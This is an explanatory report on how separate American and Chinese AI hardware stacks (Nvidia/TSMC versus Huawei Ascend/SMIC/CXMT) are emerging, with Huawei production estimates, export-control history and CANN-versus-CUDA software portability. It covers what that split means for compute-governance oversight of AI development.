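# Separate American and Chinese AI hardware stacks, and what they would mean for safety oversight

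## What an AI hardware stack is, and why oversight depends on it

An AI hardware stack is the set of layers that developers need to train and run AI models, from the factories that make the chips up to the models themselves. For most of the past decade, developers built the majority of large AI models on one stack, based on chips and software from the American company Nvidia. Since 2019 the United States has cut Chinese firms off from more and more of that stack. China has used money and political pressure to support a replacement centred on the telecommunications company Huawei.

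The split also matters for safety. Many proposals for overseeing dangerous AI development would have a regulator track chips, limit who gets them, or inspect how they are used. This approach is called compute governance ("compute" means computing power), and most of the proposals were developed when there was effectively only one supply chain.

### From factory to model

| Layer | What it does | American-aligned stack | Chinese stack |
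|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Makes the processor dies | TSMC (Taiwan), with machines from ASML (Netherlands) | SMIC |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, feeds it data | SK Hynix (South Korea) | CXMT |
| Chip | Does the arithmetic | Nvidia | Huawei (Ascend) |
| Interconnect | Joins many chips into one machine | Nvidia (NVLink) | Huawei (UnifiedBus) |
| Low-level software | Translates between framework and chip | Nvidia (CUDA) | Huawei (CANN) |
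| Framework | The toolkit in which developers write models | PyTorch | MindSpore, or PyTorch through a plug-in |
| Model | The finished product | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba |

The American-aligned stack depends on allies as well as the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML builds and which rely on American components. China cannot buy those machines, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, so SMIC makes Huawei's processor dies without them. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, named dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the two bottlenecks on Chinese production.

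Further up, the two stacks are less separate than the table suggests. Most developers write in PyTorch, which is open source, and PyTorch calls CUDA for them. CUDA supplies the kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular kind of chip. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, describes a cycle in which developers optimise for Nvidia chips because everyone has them, and buyers choose Nvidia because so much code is optimised for its chips. But Huawei and Nvidia are both among the companies that govern PyTorch, so the stacks split mostly below PyTorch.

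### Training and inference

Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Pre-training accounts for most of this computation, and post-training refines the result. Inference is running the finished model. The chip first processes the whole input at once, which is called prefill, and then produces the output one token at a time, which is called decode. A token is a word or a piece of one.

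These jobs strain different parts of the hardware. Training and prefill keep the arithmetic units busy. Decode leaves them mostly idle, because the chip has to fetch weights from memory again for each new token and does little computation with them. IFP therefore treats processing power as the usual limit on training and memory bandwidth as the usual limit on inference. A chip can be poor at training and still be good at inference.

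A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can then run it, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Serving millions of users takes many more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) cites older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that put inference, the running of trained models, at 80 to 90 per cent of the machine-learning work on their hardware.

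### What can cross from one stack to the other

How incompatible two stacks are depends on what an engineer is moving between them. A model's weights are a file. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The engineer may have to convert the file to a different number format, but doesn't have to retrain the model.

Most framework code can also be moved to another maker's chips. Huawei's plug-in, torch_npu, lets standard PyTorch code run on Ascend chips. According to Bruegel, this lowers the biggest barrier to switching, though Chinese developers still report serious usability problems with CANN, the Huawei software underneath. Kernels are harder to move because a fast kernel is written for the memory layout and arithmetic units of one chip design. Developers have to rewrite it for another maker's chip and then tune it, often at length.

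The hardest task is getting chips from different makers to share one training job. Thousands of chips compute parts of the same update to the weights and must exchange results at every step. They do this over links and communication software that each maker builds for its own products. The slowest chip also holds up the rest. Combining different makers' chips is possible in principle, but a developer who owns 5,000 Nvidia chips and 5,000 Ascends will usually treat them as two clusters.

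So a finished model is much easier to move between the two stacks than the work of making it. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, already engineers its models for both Nvidia and Huawei processors. This is a problem for oversight because a government that missed a dangerous model during training could not rely on foreign hardware being unable to run it.

### Why chips looked like the right thing to govern

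People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but they cannot copy a chip. Sastry and colleagues based the standard case for compute governance on this difference, and identified four properties that make computing power governable.

Large installations are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI in 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can disconnect an unwanted user. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Chips are also countable because they come in units with published specifications. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI, could therefore put the world's cumulative stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s.

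The last property is that chips came from very few suppliers. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip), TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and ASML was the only maker of EUV machines. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) noted that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

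Only this last property strictly depends on a shared supply chain. But concentration strengthens the other three, and a second chain affects each differently.

Separate stacks would barely affect detection. A data centre full of Ascend chips shows up on satellite images like any other, and it may be easier to spot, since Bruegel cites estimates that Huawei's systems use two to four times the energy for equivalent output. Exclusion would still work within a data centre, where the operator can lock a user out, but not between countries, because Washington can deny China chips only while China has no other supplier. Counting would be partly affected. The same arithmetic works for any chip, but it has to start from somebody's records, and Epoch AI has most confidence in its Nvidia figures because Nvidia discloses so much.

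The loss matters because the favoured method of verification relies on factory records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training could let many scattered sites work as one.

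Researchers disagree about how much a Chinese supply chain damages this plan. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that manufacturing is still concentrated enough to make hardware oversight practical, but that this window is narrowing. Barnett warns that a more diffuse chain would make new chips substantially harder to track. Belfield, a year earlier, expected the concentration to last for the foreseeable future. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledge China's emerging supply chain but still judge monitoring feasible. They would start monitoring at HBM production and processor die fabrication, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly.

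Distinguishing concentration from control resolves part of the disagreement. Two supply chains can still each depend on only a few companies. If China has one main foundry and one main chip designer, inspectors under a treaty have a few more sites to visit, but inspection remains workable. Without a treaty, the United States and its allies have no way to see into those sites or shut them off. The second chain first reduces their leverage, and they lose the ability to count chips only if Beijing refuses to cooperate.

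The Chinese chain is also still much smaller. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Compute governance also has problems unrelated to the split. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor that Barnett puts between 3 and 60. At the upper end, any fixed limit on computing power would become obsolete very quickly.

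### Two units of computing power

American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The official definition of total processing performance (TPP), in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims, excluding gains from skipping zeros in the data. Supercomputing specialist Glenn K. Lockwood's *peak FLOPS* gives the H100 a rate of 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,830, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest controls apply regardless of the chip's size.

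Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to sell to China within the rules. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia deliberately kept this below 2,400, the rules' second threshold, which applies to chips with less performance per square millimetre.

The other common unit, the H100-equivalent, compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit operations. The H20 can perform 296 trillion of these per second and the H100 about 1,979 trillion, so one H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. TPP gives the same ratio, because halving the bit length usually doubles the speed.

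Both units are based on a chip's specifications and leave out memory. The H20 has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so rating it at 0.15 of an H100 greatly understates its usefulness for decode. But an H100-equivalent of Huawei's Ascend chips is probably worth less in training than an actual H100. IFP reported at the end of 2025 that the software for Huawei's chips malfunctioned often enough, especially in large clusters, to make the real gap with Nvidia wider than the specifications show.

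### The export controls up to early 2025

In 2019 the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist, which cut the company off from advanced American chips and chipmaking technology. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the policy to China as a whole, with controls on advanced AI chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (Federal Register, 2023). Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that complied with the new limits, and DeepSeek used it for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). In October 2023 the bureau replaced the limit on how fast a chip communicates with other chips with a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the die (National Law Review, 2023). The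 AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences worldwide. It gave 18 allies unlimited supply, set a presumption of denial for China and other arms-embargoed countries, and gave every other country a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That allocation equals just under 50,000 H100s, at 15,830 TPP each. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026 in a new rule on rented computing power, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

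### What would make the split durable

A durable split means two stacks that would stay apart even if nobody forced them to. Whether one exists comes down to three tests.

The first is separate supply, which means that each side can make its chips without parts or machines that the other could withhold. Different chips can still share a supply chain. Google designs its own AI processors, called TPUs, and writes its own software for them, but it relies on the same outside foundry and memory makers as Nvidia. Someone counting chips at the factory would therefore see a single supply chain. A Chinese chip that needed imported memory would not have a separate supply either.

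The second test is whether moving software from one stack to the other is costly. If a company can move its models to another maker's chips in a week, it will go back to whichever chip is cheapest as soon as that is politically possible. If the move takes a team of engineers most of a year, the company will probably stay where it is. The answer may well differ between inference and training, since a training run depends on far more of the stack working at once.

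The third test is whether the split would persist if governments lifted their restrictions. It is the hardest to apply because they have not lifted them. The best available evidence is what Chinese buyers do when Washington loosens its controls. That evidence is ambiguous because Beijing also has restrictions, and a Chinese company that stops buying Nvidia chips may be following government instructions rather than its own preference. It is also unclear how much of the split the American controls caused. Sastry and colleagues recorded the concern that the controls were speeding up China's drive for independence, and the counterargument that the drive began long before 2022. In the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said that China was unlikely to change its pursuit of self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia could sell there. If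 he is right, the split could continue after the American controls end but still depend on Chinese restrictions.

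## Huawei's chip programme: how much computing power a Chinese supply chain can provide

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, so its output is a good guide to how large a separate Chinese stack could be. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together will have just under 4 per cent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia will ship. Even that output depends heavily on foreign memory.

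### The Ascend chips

Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Huawei designed it, but foreign companies made many of its most important parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Its successor, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC. Each chip still has two processor dies, but Huawei shrank them from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to get more working dies out of each wafer, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

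Huawei pairs the same processor with two kinds of memory. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the company, explained why in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a speech at its annual conference. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory and is for prefill, which needs less bandwidth. The 950DT has faster memory and is for decode and training. Xu described both kinds as Huawei's own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type that CXMT already makes in quantity. In a purported image of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM.

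| Chip | Availability | Peak 4-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | not supported | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 4 | about 8 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | On sale | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 35 | 22 |

The 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS (a thousand trillion operations per second) with 8-bit numbers, about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The 910C, which the 950 replaces, comes closer to the H100. Xu gave a speed of 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 910Cs, or 0.78 PFLOPS each. That is 79% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 51% for the 950 in 8-bit arithmetic. The 950 probably rates lower because its dies are smaller.

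In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of its next generation of AI chips. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). The 970 is still due in 2028, and a 980 is due in 2029. The Indian business newspaper Mint reported that, based on published specifications, none of the planned chips individually matches the best Nvidia chips available today.

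### How Epoch AI reaches its estimate

Epoch AI bases its estimate on memory because it expects HBM to limit Huawei's production before anything else does. It estimates how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026, then converts those chips to H100-equivalents, using 16-bit speeds for the 910C because it has no 8-bit mode. Multiplying Epoch AI's unit counts, shown below, by the values calculated above gives its published total.

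| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |

Epoch AI bases its 910C figure on Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory. Chinese firms bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei. It subtracts the memory in about 300,000 of the older 910B chips and 610,000 910Cs, and allows for losing a fifth of the memory in packaging. The rest is enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for 150,000 more.

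Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will get 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026, which leads to an estimate of 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia would ship about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip would be nearly seven times as fast, so its total computing power would be about 25 times Huawei's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's share reaches only 6 per cent.

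The inputs vary in quality. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative and the exact mix of chips uncertain. Epoch AI's total matches the 1.5 million chips that Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal, but the match is limited evidence because half of the total is the 950PR figure, which also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

In the table, chips with foreign HBM provide about 43 per cent of Huawei's computing power in 2026, so China's supply is not yet fully separate. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out during the year. After that, Huawei will be limited to the HBM that Chinese factories make and smugglers bring in.

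### Why memory limits output first

Most of China's HBM will come from CXMT. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will get 75 per cent of that output in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers compete for it. A smaller maker, XMC, adds a tenth of CXMT's volume, all of which goes to Huawei. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip.

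With only this Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million. These estimates span a wide range, but Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's throughout it.

Two ratios make up the gap:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, and its chips deliver 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei can get from Chinese-made memory. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 times, because CXMT will have expanded and will waste less of what it makes. But Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte rises to 9 times as it moves to faster chips, so its total advantage is still about 100 times. From then on, Huawei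 would gain more from better processors than from more memory.

Epoch AI built this model before Huawei brought the 960 forward, but the earlier date probably makes little difference to the results. The 960 has twice the computing power and twice the memory capacity of the 950, so a given amount of HBM supports about the same total computing power with either chip.

The 1 per cent figure understates what a Chinese supply chain could provide, because it leaves out chips that don't need HBM. Including the 950PR raises the 2026 total that could be made entirely in China from 120,000 to about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later chips would not need HBM, but Huawei has since announced a 960PR. If its memory is like the 950PR's, output in 2027 and 2028 could be well above the HBM-only estimate, though the additional computing power would mainly be useful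 for prefill.

CXMT probably has enough factory space. It made 270,000 wafers a month in 2025, 68 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Geopolitical Monitor, a Canadian publication on international affairs. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply about 350,000 a month by the end of 2026, which would be slower growth. Turning those wafers into HBM is harder. CXMT began mass-producing HBM2, an old generation, in 2024 and is still developing HBM3 and HBM3E. Its yields, the share of its output that works, are uncertain.

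Huawei would remain well behind Nvidia even if Chinese production expanded quickly. In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for 2030, Chinese factories start 18 times as many high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### SMIC and the limits of older lithography

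SMIC prints its chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older technology than EUV. To make very small features, it has to expose the same layer several times, which slows production and makes errors more likely. Its most advanced process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and Xu has said that mainland China will lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time.

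SMIC's most advanced chips cost 40 to 50 per cent more to make than TSMC's equivalents, and its yield is about a third of TSMC's, according to estimates cited by the Asia Society, a New York policy institute. The institute uses these figures to argue for keeping the American export controls.

Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the 950 and the 970. SMIC's next process will add only about 20 per cent more transistors per square millimetre, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Both changes raise the number of faulty chips. Epoch AI assumes that SMIC and the packaging companies can keep up with the supply of memory. If they cannot, its figures for Chinese production are upper limits.

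### LogicFolding

Huawei hopes to work around SMIC's limits by stacking processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area without shrinking the transistors. Some signals also travel a shorter distance, because they can cross between layers instead of running across a large die.

Huawei is starting with phone processors. Its 2026 Kirin chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million the year before. Huawei reports a 41 per cent saving in power and a 13 per cent increase in clock speed, but it measured these at different settings, so the chip cannot deliver both at once. Huawei aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, which would match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

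The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is not due until 2030. Large dies are much harder to stack. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies with the same defect density would. Both dies in a stack have to work, so about half of the phone stacks would be usable and about 1 per cent of the large ones. For two 400-square-millimetre dies, the size in the Ascend 950, the figure would be about 12 per cent. Heat is another problem, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds.

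Huawei can at least buy most of the equipment it needs to stack dies. American controls do not cover the machines that bond the layers, though they do cover some of the tools needed for three or more layers. China's share of revenue at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 45 per cent by the fourth quarter. Nvidia also expects to stack dies in its Feynman generation, which is due in 2028, two years before the first stacked Ascend, and would use a much denser TSMC process.

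### Joining many weak chips into one machine

Until then, Huawei is mainly compensating for weak chips by connecting more of them. CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910Cs across 16 racks, so that software can treat them as a single computer. Nvidia's NVL72 uses the company's own high-speed connection, NVLink, to link 72 chips in one rack. In both systems, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Each CloudMatrix chip can send 0.4 terabytes per second, compared with 0.9 in Nvidia's current rack and 1.8 in the Rubin version.

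Huawei's larger machine, CloudMatrix, needs much more electricity than Nvidia's rack. According to Geopolitical Monitor, it outperforms the rack but does materially less work per watt, which is consistent with Bruegel's range of two to four times the energy for the same output. The older manufacturing process and the number of chips account for part of the difference, and the wiring adds to it. Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, so Huawei has to use optical links between racks, while Nvidia's links fit inside one rack and can be copper.

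Huawei's newest system, the Atlas 960E, indicates how much power those links use. Announced in September 2026, it joins up to 4,096 Ascend 960s and converts electrical signals to light close to the chips. This replaces about 48,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 new units and saves more than 550 kilowatts, according to TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD aims to surpass Nvidia AI hardware in China*. That is more than 130 watts per chip. Geopolitical Monitor argues that Beijing can tolerate the inefficiency because its immediate aim is to have a domestic supply at all.

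Performance is also less predictable. The largest version of Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, one of its large multi-chip systems, would have 8,192 chips, too many for Huawei to connect to each other at full speed. It puts 64 in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and connects eight groups through another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip may have to queue on shared links. Each chip's advertised connection speed is only the rate at which it can send data into the network. How fast a job runs therefore depends on which chips exchange data and on how well the software keeps those exchanges between nearby chips.

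UnifiedBus, Huawei's communication protocol, is supposed to make this easier. It gives processors, memory and storage in different racks a common way to exchange data, so the system doesn't have to translate between protocols. Huawei (2025) claims that effective computing power grows in proportion to the number of chips. Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to check this claim, such as how much data can pass between two halves of a system at once, and that current systems still use separate networks for some traffic.

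The SuperPoD design suits the many recent models that consist of numerous specialised parts, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A large SuperPoD can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip has less to store and compute. The chips then exchange many very small messages, for which the bandwidth of each link matters less. Nvidia's design has a weakness here, because each chip's connection drops to a ninth of its speed when data leaves the rack.

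Xu said the planned Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as an Nvidia rack then called the NVL144, and 6.7 times the computing power. He counted each of the rack's 144 dies as a processor, but an Nvidia chip contains two dies, so his figures imply that each Nvidia chip would have about 17 times the computing power of a Huawei Ascend chip. Epoch AI puts the ratio at 17.5. Xu was also comparing 160 Huawei cabinets with a single Nvidia rack, and an Nvidia customer can buy more racks.

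Huawei's systems may be smaller in practice than on its roadmap. In 2025 it planned an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips, nearly four times as many as the 960E has. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) describes the 960E's 4,096 chips as an increase from 1,024, the size of one group in the Atlas 950. That suggests Huawei has been selling the Atlas 950 in single groups rather than as the 8,192-chip system it advertised.

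Reports also conflict on which systems Huawei has delivered. The company says it has shipped more than 1,000, up from about 300 a year earlier. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) says these are Atlas 950s, while TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says they use the older 910C. TechNode is almost certainly right. A thousand full-size Atlas 950s would need more than 8 million chips, over five times Huawei's estimated production for 2026. A thousand 910C systems with 384 chips each would need 384,000 chips, which fits Epoch AI's production figures.

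### The case for a higher estimate

Some analysts think peak speeds understate the performance of Huawei's chips. Morgan Stanley found that the Ascend 950 produces 50 to 150 per cent more tokens per second than Nvidia's H20, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. The result is plausible, since the 950 has more than three times the H20's 8-bit speed and the 950DT matches the H20's memory bandwidth. But the H20 is a chip Nvidia weakened for export, so the result shows that Chinese buyers have a good substitute for it and gives little indication of how far Huawei is behind the B300.

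Huawei comes closer to Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters most for decode, than on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, it will ship 1.4 per cent as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar. That makes the 950DT attractive for running models, although it does not increase the number of chips Huawei can sell.

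Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan argues that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Better systems could raise the share of peak speed that Huawei's customers actually get. For now, that share is probably smaller than what Nvidia's customers get, because Huawei's CANN software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The bank also expects Chinese companies to supply 86 per cent of their home market by 2030, Mint reports. That forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's, because Chinese suppliers could take nearly the whole market while China still had far less computing power than the United States.

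### What the Chinese supply is enough for

Chinese demand for AI chips already exceeds supply. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were short, according to The Straits Times. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, had to cap new daily subscriptions to its coding product at 20 per cent of their earlier level after demand overwhelmed its servers, the Asia Society reports. If Chinese companies lost access to foreign chips and memory now, they could not both serve their present users and train models on the scale of their American competitors.

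A single large training run needs far less computing power than the whole industry does. Barnett put the requirement for a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 950DTs that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 are equivalent on paper to about 120,000 H100s, and the annual figure could reach 1 million by 2028. If Beijing gave one developer priority, and if the software could keep that many Ascends working together, an all-Chinese supply could support a frontier training run despite a 25-fold American lead in total output, even while the rest of the industry was short of chips.

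## CANN and CUDA: what software can and cannot move between chips

CUDA and CANN do the same job for different chips, so plain PyTorch code usually runs on either with few changes. But the newest large models rely on many hand-tuned kernels, which need more extensive changes.

### One attention operation on two chips

Language models use an operation called attention to work out how much each token should draw on the others:

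attention = softmax(Q × Kᵀ ÷ √d + mask) × V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers with one row per token, and d is the length of a row in Q. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for every pair of tokens. The mask rules out pairs the model must not use, such as a token and one that comes later in the text. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the last multiplication uses those weights to mix the rows of V.

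A developer can request all of this with the same single line of PyTorch on either chip. PyTorch then checks which kind of chip holds the data and calls different software for each.

| Stage | Nvidia | Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's code | PyTorch's attention function | The same function |
| Link to the chip | CUDA support built into PyTorch | Huawei's torch_npu plug-in |
| Kernel | FlashAttention, or separate steps from Nvidia's libraries | CANN's fused attention operator, or separate steps from CANN's library |
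| Data movement on the chip | Hardware switches between threads while data arrives | The kernel schedules each transfer itself |

According to McMahon, in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, Huawei keeps torch_npu outside PyTorch's main code and connects it through PrivateUse1, an interface PyTorch provides for new hardware. Even code that names CUDA can often stay as it is. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image-and-text model whose developers added one import at the start of each program, which redirected every CUDA call to the Ascend chip.

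The choice of kernel has a large effect on speed. If the chip carries out attention one step at a time, it has to write the whole table of scores to memory and read it back for the next step. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *FastAttention* that the mask alone takes up 8 gigabytes for an input of 64,000 tokens. FlashAttention, the standard solution on Nvidia chips, is a fused kernel, which combines several steps into one. It works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory and finishes all the steps on one block before starting the next.

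FlashAttention's design doesn't suit an Ascend chip. On an Nvidia chip, the units that multiply matrices and the units that do everything else exchange data through fast shared memory. Ascend has a Cube unit for matrices and a Vector unit for the rest, and they exchange data through slower, more distant memory. FlashAttention's small blocks therefore leave the two units waiting for each other. Lin and colleagues, who included Huawei researchers, had the units exchange large blocks and split these into smaller ones inside the Cube unit. The Cube unit multiplies the next block while the Vector unit computes the softmax for the current one. Their kernel ran up to 10.7 times as fast as unfused attention, and Meta's Llama-7B model produced up to 5.16 times as much output with it.

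*Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) traces the difficulty to how the two designs handle delays. A GPU has many threads and switches to another when one is waiting for data. An Ascend kernel has to plan transfers, overlaps and waiting points in advance, and its block sizes determine all three. Block sizes that work well on one chip can therefore work poorly on the other. The Ascend 950 can also run GPU-style threads, which may make some kernels easier to move.

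Kernels can also be hard to move between Nvidia's own chips. Lin and colleagues found that FlashAttention2 would not run on the V100, an older Nvidia chip, because it uses matrix instructions the chip lacks. They had to rearrange its data to fit the V100's older instructions.

### When a fused kernel has no counterpart

Developers who cannot find a fused kernel for their chip can use the slower separate steps, write a replacement, or change the model. The developers of the image-and-text model mostly wrote replacements. One component depended on a FlashAttention package that doesn't exist for Ascend, so they rebuilt it with CANN's own operators. They also replaced a kernel that runs the model's experts. CANN's operator for this could run the model but not train it, because it had no backward pass (the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights), so they wrote one.

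Two other differences caused no error message. In a mask for PyTorch's attention function, "true" means that a pair of tokens may be used, while for CANN's operator it means that the pair must not be used. A developer who passed the mask across unchanged would get a model that used exactly the wrong tokens. In a separate mode for inputs of varying length, CANN's operator ignored the mask. The developers caught both problems, and trained the model on 1,024 Ascend 910Bs and a reference version on Nvidia chips. Ascend had an advantage when running the model, because CANN had an operator that could load the trained experts directly, while the Nvidia version had to convert them first and keep a second copy.

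*PanguMotion* (2026) describes developers changing the model instead, in this case one that predicts how vehicles will move. The original model used neighbourhood attention, which compares each item only with those near it, but the available kernel required a GPU. The developers substituted ordinary attention and reported a similar response time. This substitution may be acceptable for a small model, but it could require much more computation in a large language model with long inputs.

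### What keeps developers on CUDA

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, when few programmers used graphics chips for anything but graphics. Developers had little reason to write CUDA programs until enough people owned chips that could run them, and buyers had little reason to want those chips without programs. Nvidia got around this by making CUDA work on its gaming cards, which many people already owned, and by giving the software away. It also sent engineers to help researchers move their programs to CUDA. By 2012, when an image recogniser called AlexNet, trained on Nvidia chips, drew attention to deep learning, CUDA had been available for five years. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, 11 years after CUDA.

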